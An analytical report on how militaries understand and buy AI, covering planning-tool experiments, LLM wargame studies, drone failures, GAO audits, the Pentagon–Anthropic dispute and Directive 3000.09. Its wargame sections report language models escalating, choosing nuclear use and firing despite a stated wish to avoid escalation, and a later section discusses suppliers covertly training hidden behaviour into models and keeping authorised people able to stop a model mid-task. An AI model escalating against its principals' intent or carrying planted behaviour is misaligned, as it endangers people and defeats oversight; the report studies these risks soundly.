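Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool's plans in DASH-3 were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the human planners, and that observers noticed no hallucinations. This is strong evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat people at a demanding planning task, but the comparison favoured the machine in several ways. It set the best of several tools against the human planners in general. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, explained that the scenario deliberately took the human planners outside their normal training.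 One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work under time pressure.

The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefings into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The human planners often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while "the computer does not forget". A commander used to human staff would know to look for forgotten details late in a stressful shift. But a tool like this one probably needs checking for other things, such as facts missing from its data.

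DASH-3 also gives little evidence of whether developers had fixed the problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield or delaying flights. A tool could handle a closed airfield and still choose an infrared weapon for a cloudy day. An officer who read only the headline figures might conclude that the tools had learned from the mistakes of DASH-2, as a human team would.

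The experiments of 2026 linked several tools. In MASH, one tool identified possible targets or threats, another matched them to weapons or other capabilities, and a third drew up plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the July experiment but gives no accuracy figure.

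Accuracy matters more once tools are linked, because one tool's mistake becomes the next one's input. Drawing up plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If a separate tool handled each step and was right 97 percent of the time, and if errors were independent and nobody caught them, about 67 percent of plans would have no mistakes (0.97^13). People who pass work along a chain often question anything that looks odd. Developers would have to build such checks into the software, or the Air Force would have to leave officers between the steps.

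### A good record and a commander's intent

A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, written so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation. A staff officer with a good record in exercises has probably learned to read such statements as the commander means them. Wargames provide some evidence on whether the same is true of language models.

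Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a war game about a fictional crisis near Taiwan with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. The players' briefing listed three presidential priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation with China. The researchers tested the models with and without these priorities in the briefing. With them, GPT-3.5 more often chose to fire at Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon.

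Protecting American lives came first on the list, so this isn't plain disobedience. But a president who asked a staff to avoid escalation would be surprised if the request led to more shooting. The expert teams always had the priorities, so the study can't show whether people would have reacted the same way.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The least capable model resembled the experts most, which is a good reason not to treat resemblance to people as a measure of skill. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

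That last result bears on a suggestion by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, to build "personas of commanders and operators" into wargames (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o and may play such roles better. Before treating a persona as a guide to how a Chinese admiral would behave, the Air Force could give a model two opposite personas and check whether its moves differ.

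Newer studies mostly lack a comparable group of experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with MBA students. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, an institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which an AI system played Russia against NATO in the Arctic to test it as an opponent. Payne's models played only one another. Lamparth's study therefore remains the most direct comparison with national security experts, but the models it used are now obsolete.

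Payne's games drew attention for their violence. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), according to *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). No model ever backed down completely. Since no people played the same scenarios, the results can't show that the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been. In the first part of Lamparth's game, the simulated teams chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so Payne's description of those models as significantly more aggressive than the experts is too simple.

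By contrast, in an earlier simulated conflict over Taiwan, described in NSI's *Artificial Instinct*, the humans kept escalating while the AI system played defensively. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players and argue that the source of AI escalation is still unknown. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which all five models tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably.

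It may be a mistake to look for a model's temperament. Calling an officer aggressive is useful because people's temperaments are fairly stable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research showing that a model's choices in a crisis can change when someone rewords the prompt or runs it again. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. It played passively without a deadline, but with one it was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack. These rates are rough because they come from only about a dozen games against rival models. But a commander who had watched only the open-ended games would have called the model cautious, and would have been wrong about how it played under a deadline. People also behave differently under deadlines, but commanders have seen how their own staffs respond to them.

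### Where the comparison with people helps

Some comparisons with people are useful, especially those that borrow a procedure without assuming that the machine has a humanlike mind. A driving examiner can judge whether a learner drives safely without knowing how the learner's brain works. Militaries could likewise give autonomous systems a practical test, then permit them to operate only in certain conditions. Pilots, for example, need an additional rating to fly in cloud. An image-recognition system might similarly be licensed for summer imagery from one sensor and have to pass another test before being used on snowy scenes.

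The examination would have to be much longer than a driving test, though, because a recogniser's skill carries over to new conditions less reliably than a driver's. Testers need 299 pictures of buses just to show that the recogniser labels fewer than one bus in a hundred as a launcher. The licence would also have to apply to only one set of weights and lapse when developers retrained the model.

Another problem with licensing a machine as if it were a person is that every copy has the same flaws. If three analysts each miss 10 percent of launchers, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same launcher only once in a thousand times. Three copies of a recogniser with the same miss rate, given the same picture, will all miss it 10 percent of the time, so the second and third copies add nothing. Real analysts share some blind spots, so the actual difference is smaller, but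 a headquarters that relies on one model for several checks may believe it has more protection than it does. Probasco and colleagues would apply the licensing idea to people instead, by qualifying the operators of decision support systems and certifying the units that use them.

A headquarters could also borrow from security practice and treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control, and make sure an authorised person can always stop it mid-task. This approach doesn't depend on whether the model understands anything. A bank limits what a trusted clerk can do alone because it can't read the clerk's mind. For the same reason, a headquarters could let a planning tool read its data but not issue orders.

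Assuming that a model behaves like ordinary software or like a person doesn't help much in predicting how it will respond to the wording of a task. According to research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, rewording a prompt can change a model's choices in a crisis. It might also change how well the model works. For example, a planning tool might produce worse routes if the user calls the mission a strike instead of a rescue.

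Someone who held the software assumption would not expect the stated purpose to matter if the routing problem was the same. The humanlike assumption is slightly more useful here, because people sometimes work badly on projects they dislike. But a commander using it would have no reason to expect this effect in one version of the tool and not in the next.

Testers could look for such a difference by giving the tool the same routing problem described as a strike, a rescue and an exercise, and comparing the plans. They would have to run each description several times, because a model's answers can vary even when the wording stays the same.

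## How do mistaken assumptions shape what militaries buy?

Testers can give a planning tool the same problem in three different wordings only if the purchase contract lets them run the tool and someone has budgeted for the work. A program office often settles both points before any officer has tried the product. These early decisions therefore strongly affect what a general can later find out about a target recogniser, and whether anyone can fix its faults.

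### From requirement to upkeep

A purchase begins with a requirement, a statement of what the product must do. Suppose the program office asks for a recogniser that "identifies vehicles with 95 percent accuracy". An official who writes such a requirement is making the software assumption. The requirement doesn't specify the sensor, the viewing angle, the season or the mix of vehicles, so a contractor could meet it with summer pictures from one camera. The government would then have little ground to complain when the program failed in snow.

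A better requirement might specify that the recogniser must find nine in ten launchers in overhead images from a named sensor, in snow as well as in summer, while wrongly flagging no more than one in a hundred other vehicles. It would also specify a test on pictures the contractor has never seen. Many buyers lack the expertise to write such a requirement. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at all five federal agencies interviewed, including the Department of Defense, reported too little access to experts such as data scientists.

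The contractor then demonstrates the product. Officers who watch it pick out a half-hidden launcher may assume that it works as a human would and expect it to handle every easier case. A short demonstration is also weak statistical evidence. A recogniser that mislabels one vehicle in ten would still label 20 vehicles correctly about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20), even if the contractor did not choose the vehicles.

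The contract also determines who may change the system later. A buyer of conventional software mostly wants rights to the source code, but the recogniser's code matters much less than its weights, its labelled training pictures and permission for someone else to retrain it. Without these, only the original contractor can adapt the program to snow, and it can charge what it likes. Jon Ludwigson, who directs GAO's work on defence contracting, said on a podcast that private companies spell out such rights so that they "don't get bound to a single vendor", MeriTalk reported.

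Government buyers find it hard to work out which data rights they need. Officials at Maven, a Pentagon program that searches imagery for possible targets for people to assess, told GAO that they had struggled with this. They still wanted more training after holding a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff.

After delivery, the recogniser needs new labelled pictures, repeated tests and sometimes retraining. Buyers may not budget for this if they expect the system to improve with experience, as a new analyst would. Official definitions encourage that expectation. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier audit, defines AI as systems that, among other things, "continually get better at their assigned tasks", and the 2026 audit takes a similar definition from federal law. The recogniser doesn't improve with use because its weights are fixed, but GAO is still right that agencies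 have to keep assessing the AI they buy.

Upkeep can also cost more than buyers expect. Staff at Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure for AI, told GAO that buyers often count only the cost of training a model and overlook the computing it will need for years afterwards. Licences can be expensive too. The Army received a proposal for AI targeting software on the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle, at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The total would have passed $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of roughly 1,700 vehicles. In this case the buyers did work out the running costs before signing, and the Army rejected the offer and is looking for cheaper terms.

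### Boats that stopped and drones that fell

The best-known recent failures of autonomous equipment seem to have had little to do with machine learning. In 2023, the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion program to buy thousands of aerial and maritime drones and the software to control them. The Navy committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, a maker of uncrewed speedboats, hoping for a fleet that could move in swarms without human command. In a LinkedIn post in April 2025, the Navy office that buys such boats announced a successful demonstration of the control software and called it "a major step forward".

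That summer, Reuters reported two accidents. During a July test off California, meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

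A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. This account comes from one anonymous source, and neither the companies nor the Navy publicly explained the accidents. If it is right, the fault was in how two programs exchanged messages, which is a familiar problem in conventional software. Nothing in the account suggests that a model misinterpreted camera images.

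Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* retells a Wall Street Journal report of another trial that went wrong, in May. About 30 Navy drone boats running Lattice, the autonomy software of the defence company Anduril, rejected their inputs and went idle. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. The boats may have been following a safety rule that a programmer wrote to stop them when a command looks wrong, but 30 idle boats in the dark are a hazard to everyone else.

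The boats are therefore weak evidence that buyers misunderstood learned systems. They are better evidence of the limits of demonstrations, because a good showing in April did not establish that boats and software from several companies would work together in July. The same would have been true of software with no learned part. Reuters also quotes T.X. Hammes, an autonomous weapons expert, who described a Navy used to taking years over decisions and now under pressure to move fast. In July 2026, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems across the Pentagon (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

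Anduril's aircraft had trouble as well. In November 2025, a military plane over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released an Altius, a winged drone, to test whether it could fly and conduct surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, which carries the Reuters story. Anduril had already sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023, and Britain had announced a £30 million contract to send more, according to DroneXL (2025).

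The descriptions of the Altius crashes do not identify the cause, because a nosedive could come from a jammed wing, a control fault or a bad decision by a learned program. Two reported problems with a different drone, the Ghost X, were ordinary engineering ones. Anduril blamed a crash on a rotor malfunction that it said it had fixed, and an Army major who had worked with the aircraft wanted better power management in extreme cold.

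Anduril's spokesperson told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. The company has a point, because if a program never fails a test, its tests are probably too easy. But hours flown in demonstrations and good weather are weak evidence of how the drones perform in the conditions in which they fell, so a buyer would need the failures and the hours broken down by condition.

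### Maven and the damage detector

Audits provide clearer, though less dramatic, evidence about learned systems. GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth, four of them at the Department of Defense, and read 44 contracts and agreements. The auditors picked the 13 for variety, so the results can't show how common any problem is.

Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they couldn't hold contractors to their weekly deliverables, since the contracts didn't state clearly what those had to achieve. The government therefore had no agreed way to tell whether the learned models worked well. Maven's staff have since written measures of model performance into their plans for later contracts, and they now give several companies small contracts to test their products before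 committing to a large one.

In the same audit, the clearest example of a learned component at fault comes from a civilian purchase. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assessed storm and disaster damage to buildings from aerial images. Staff found that it was poor at telling types of dwelling apart, and expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. This is distribution shift, the same problem the Air Force had with its overhead missile pictures. FEMA passed the criticism to the contractor but didn't record it, and kept the contractor for another 12 months. By February 2026 the agency had retired the system.

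FEMA's staff understood the model's weakness, but a colleague who used the same contract in another part of the country would have had no record to learn from. GAO reviewed purchases at four agencies and found that none required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases. The Department of Defense agreed to start doing so.

The Pentagon and the individual services have also been slow to issue guidance on buying AI. In its 2023 audit, GAO found that neither the department as a whole nor the services had any, and made four recommendations to fix this. All four were still open in GAO's 2025 status notes, though GAO counted the department-wide one as partly addressed. The Army and Navy were waiting for the department to issue its guidance first. Since then, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 has given the Pentagon 120 days, until early October, to review how it buys advanced models. The memorandum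 emphasises speed, whereas GAO had asked for guidance on the particular difficulties of buying AI, such as rights to data.

### What engineers blame

RAND, an American research organisation, asked the people who build AI systems why projects fail. For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024, researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience in industry or academia. They sorted the answers into five causes:

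- leaders misunderstand, or fail to explain, which problem the AI should solve
- the organisation lacks the data to train a good model
- engineers chase new technology instead of the users' problem
- the organisation spends too little on infrastructure
- the problem is too hard for current AI

The first cause is a misunderstanding that doesn't quite match either of the two assumptions. For example, a brigade that needs to know whether launchers have moved since yesterday might order a program that identifies types of vehicle. The program could work perfectly and still be useless, even if the officer who ordered it knew exactly how it was trained. RAND found that many leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring and cleaning data. This is closer to the software assumption, because a programmer can write a fuel warning without collecting any examples. The last cause has become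 outdated fastest, since AI can now do much that it couldn't in 2024.

Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that the RAND study's sample was small and mostly made up of engineers who weren't managers, and such people may be quick to blame those above them. Interviews about failure also can't show how often the leaders of successful projects were just as confused. The projects were civilian, so a program office with military secrecy and a yearly budget from Congress may fail in other ways. The study's often-quoted figure, that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects, comes from outside estimates rather than RAND's own measurements, as ITPro makes clear.

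### Who decides that a model is reliable enough?

In early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, over whether the supplier or the buyer should judge if a model is reliable enough for a particular use. Every purchase of a machine-learning system raises this question.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department were looser than its commercial ones, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and described the change as a race. The strategy ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves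 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as a sign that the department would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail the emails and meeting in which both sides set out their reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He wrote that the company based its limits on its "understanding of how these particular models behave" and was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Reliability was only part of the dispute. On surveillance, he argued mainly that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and the company also appealed to its own values.

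Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the meeting on 24 February, but told the company that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, objected that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is what the company meant, the objection is strong, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

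Anthropic had trained Claude and seen how it failed across many tasks, but it couldn't see how the department was using it. The department knew its missions and could test Claude under its own conditions. A use can be lawful and still be beyond what the model can do, so "any lawful use" is not a sufficient standard. If the supplier's limit is removed, the department's own testers have to judge what the model can do, and their manual doesn't yet cover chatbots. But a flat ban is crude, because it doesn't specify what error rate would be good enough, or under what conditions.

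Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that label in 2010 to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The formal notices followed in early March under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains.

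In his four-page memo supporting the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by the company. Undisputed evidence in the California case contradicted both claims. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, its weights don't change, and Anthropic can't reach it, alter it or shut it down. To change it, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

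Michael's fear makes more sense for ordinary software, which suppliers update remotely, or for a commercial chatbot that staff use over a network. A learned system's performance can also drift, but usually because the world changes while the weights stay the same. Replacing Claude with another company's model would not prevent that drift.

The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair process and broken the law on supply chain risks. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

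The federal appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it on defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree to do so.

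Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, gave a stronger version of the department's argument than Michael had. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the passage in which he held that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". A supplier could do that without remote access, by training the behaviour in before delivery. Neither reading the weights nor testing could rule this out, so any buyer has to trust the supplier to some extent.

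But the same is true of every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not show why its tests before deployment would miss such tampering. The remaining question was whether a company that openly refuses two uses is more likely to sabotage other uses in secret. Knowing how models work doesn't help much with that question, because it calls for a judgement about people.

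The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June while both cases were running, turned the department's position into general policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), national security agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The memorandum orders standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days and a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

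The clause on modification is sensible regardless of the dispute, because a model needs to be tested again when its weights change. The termination rule is riskier, because a supplier is often the first to know that its model is bad at something and may keep quiet if it fears losing the contract. The government could reduce that risk by distinguishing between a supplier that warns against a use and one that forbids it. For example, a contract could require the supplier to list the uses and conditions it has tested and those where it expects failure, and leave the decision about use to the department.

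In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who may set limits on its use. He would give that job to Congress. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the West Point study, finds more continuity with earlier policy than the rhetoric suggests. He also asks what the United States gains by losing the technology of a leading AI company.

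### Haste, incentives and sales talk

Officials can make bad purchases even when they understand a system well. They may be short of time, their careers may depend on fielding something, or a contractor may have oversold its product. One way to separate these causes from misunderstanding is to ask whether a buyer with the same deadline and budget, but a perfect understanding of machine learning, would have made the same decision.

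Time pressure, rather than mistaken assumptions about machine learning, probably explains several of the purchases that GAO examined. Maven's early contracts lacked requirements because the Department of Defense wanted speed. A FEMA team buying a tool to help communities plan for disasters used an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. The team knew that under this contract it couldn't require the supplier to test the product after the award, and it didn't believe that one test was enough.

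Suppliers also shape what agencies buy. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, acquired a chatbot that no official had asked for because the supplier of its building-maintenance software offered it as an extra. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, describe executives who warn audiences of agile, heavily armed enemies and then offer a product to stop them. They argue that companies mostly sell ideas and prototypes that buyers mistake for finished systems, and that fear of falling behind other countries makes this worse. Both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, so they have a stake in recommending that armed forces build up that kind of in-house expertise. But GAO's interviews with buyers who lacked experts are consistent with their argument.

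Sales talk and misunderstanding are hard to separate, because exaggerated claims are most persuasive to buyers who can't check them. Even a true accuracy figure can mislead an official who doesn't know to ask which images were used in the test.

The case that misunderstanding shapes what militaries buy is strongest for upkeep. Project Linchpin's staff told GAO that programs find it hard to predict computing costs because they are used to buying hardware. Haste is a weaker explanation for leaving these costs out, since doing so saves hardly any time. But program managers who want approval also have an incentive to make the total look small, which could also explain the omission.

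On this evidence, haste and incentives explain more of the documented failures than either assumption does. That conclusion rests largely on what officials told auditors, though, and it is easier to admit to rushing than to not understanding the product.

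## What do commanders think the rules on autonomous weapons require?

Officers have described the rules on autonomous weapons in public, so anyone can check their understanding against the text. Evidence of misunderstanding is usually less direct, because buyers rarely admit that they misunderstood a product. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled capabilities and requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He said department policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point.

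Two months later, General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said where he drew the line: for a lethal effect against another person, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". The news site Breaking Defense reported this as official policy. In 2022 Gregory Allen corrected all of them in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, pointing out that neither Directive 3000.09 nor any other department policy contained such a rule.

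Allen treats the two officers' statements as the same mistake, but Murray's is easier to defend. Pelini described a limit on his authority that did not exist, while Murray described his own limit, which he thought was "well within our current policies", and a general may be stricter than policy requires. But Murray's command helped decide what the Army would develop, so his limit could have prevented a weapon from being developed as effectively as a ban.

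The misreading has persisted since Allen corrected it. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may be true of what the forces do, but the directive doesn't require it. Three statements in five years can't show how common the error is among commanders, and the surveys of American officers and cadets measured trust and reliance, not knowledge of this policy.

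The error can do harm in two opposite ways. Pelini's office was responsible for defences against drones, which may arrive faster than a person can approve each shot. The directive permits supervised automatic weapons for defending a crewed base against such attacks and exempts them from senior review. An officer who believes these weapons are banned will not write a requirement for one, and because no request was refused, nobody will notice that the weapon is missing.

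The belief that a person must approve every shot can also reassure people who should be asking questions. A commander who holds it has less reason to ask how often the weapon mistakes a bus for a launcher, since the person approving the shot should catch the mistake, and a member of Congress who holds it may see no need for a law.

Neither the software assumption nor the humanlike assumption explains this error, because Pelini could have understood machine learning perfectly and still been wrong about the policy.

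### What counts as an autonomous weapon

According to Allen, the United States issued the first formal national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the 2023 version "a clarification, not a major change".

A weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator chooses the target or specific group of targets.

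These definitions depend on what the weapon does, not on whether it uses machine learning. Allen's example is the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that circles for up to nine hours, compares radar signals with a stored library, and dives on a source that matches. Conventional software can do this, yet the Harpy counts as autonomous. A weapon that uses a recogniser with hundreds of millions of fitted weights is semi-autonomous if an operator picks each target.

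| System | Learned? | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser on an unarmed drone | Yes | Outside the directive | No |
| Recogniser on an armed drone; operator selects each target | Yes | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a crewed base | Possibly | Autonomous | No |
| The same gun, set to fire at attacking soldiers | Possibly | Autonomous | Yes |
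| Drone that hunts radars using a stored library | No | Autonomous | Yes |
| Munition that uses the recogniser to hunt launchers by itself | Yes | Autonomous | Yes |

The gun's status changes because the exemption for defending bases covers only targeting materiel (equipment), not people. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect crewed or uncrewed vehicles and ships, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

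A general would therefore be wrong to assume that senior review exists to catch the special faults of learned systems. Two of the three systems in the table that certainly use a learned model don't need senior review. The directive has extra provisions for weapons with AI, mainly on robustness and the department's ethical principles, but they don't determine which weapons the senior officials review.

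The definition of a target group is also hard to apply to a learned system. An operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but a type of tank doesn't count as a specific group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm should search for them one by one.

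A recogniser can label an object "tank", but it isn't trained to identify whether that tank belonged to the formation the swarm was sent to attack. If the swarm attacks any tank it finds, it has arguably begun to select its own targets, although the brigade launched it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A commander who pictures the drones as scouts chasing a group they remember would not see this problem. For homing missiles, the directive relies on tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. Those tactics work less well the longer the weapon searches.

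### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Officers who remember a rule requiring "a human in the loop" are probably thinking of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which is worded differently. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

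A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon. Suppose the commander chooses a valley, a two-hour window and one type of launcher as the target, then sends a munition that finds and attacks those launchers on its own. Nobody checks an identification such as "launcher, 94%" before the munition attacks. The commander's judgment is then largely a prediction of what the munition will do in that valley, and a commander who expects it to be as accurate in winter as it was in summer will predict badly.

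This makes the commander's mental model more important than it would be under the rule Pelini described. The directive partly accounts for this. The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. They must maintain training and doctrine so that commanders also understand its limits, but they do not have to certify that commanders have been trained.

### The two approvals

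A weapon that needs senior review must have approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

The officials verify seven things at each stage. Before development, they mostly check design and plans. The weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. The design has to account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and the program needs a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests. Before fielding, the officials look for demonstrated results instead of plans, and for a final legal review. They also check that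 someone will monitor changes in the environment, the incoming data and how units use the weapon, which is a sensible defence against distribution shift.

The approvals come later than the word "development" suggests. Formal development starts only after the early design work, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A team can therefore build and try out an early prototype before it needs an under secretary's approval.

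Any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or set a time limit. A waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver, including the weapon, the reason and the expected duration.

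The most important provision for commanders in the field may be the one that bars them from modifying or using an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption, unless the senior officials approve. This would be easy to do with some weapons. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack, as Just Security reports. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously, so a software setting could determine whether a drone like this is exempt or needs two rounds of approval.

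### When developers retrain an approved weapon

Suppose the senior officials approve the launcher-hunting munition for use in the desert, with one camera, against one type of launcher. If its developers retrain the recogniser on new imagery six months later, does the approval still hold?

Under the directive, it lapses if any of five things "substantially differ" from what the officials reviewed, "so as to fall outside the scope" of their approval. The five are the system's algorithms, its missions, its operating environments, its targets and the countermeasures expected from the enemy. The reason for the retraining often settles the matter:

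- If the new pictures show launchers in snow because the unit is moving north, the intended environment has changed, and the weapon probably needs a new review.
- If they add a second type of vehicle for the munition to attack, the target set has changed.
- If they show launchers under a new kind of netting, the expected countermeasures have changed. The unit will want this update most urgently, because the enemy is already using the netting.
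- If they are simply more pictures of the same launcher in the same desert, only the weights have changed.

The last case is the hardest, because the directive doesn't define "algorithm". Retraining always changes the algorithm if the word means the fitted model, y = f(x; w) with its particular weights, but not if it means the code that multiplies and adds. An official who holds the software assumption will compare the code, find no difference and conclude that the old approval still applies.

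The directive gives no measure of "substantially" either. A useful test would be whether the new version still meets the limits that the officials relied on when they approved the old one. If they relied on an error-free trial with 299 independent pictures of buses, the new version should have to pass a trial at least as demanding. Counting changed weights would be useless, because ordinary retraining can change nearly all of them slightly. Average accuracy would be a less useful test because it can hide new mistakes about buses.

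A loose reading lets a weapon keep its old approval even after its behaviour changes. But under a strict reading, if developers retrain the munition every month and each version needs both approvals, senior officials would have to make 24 decisions a year on one weapon. Allen warned in 2022 that such a rule could make an already formidable process insurmountable. During any delay, the unit would also keep using a model that performs badly against the new netting.

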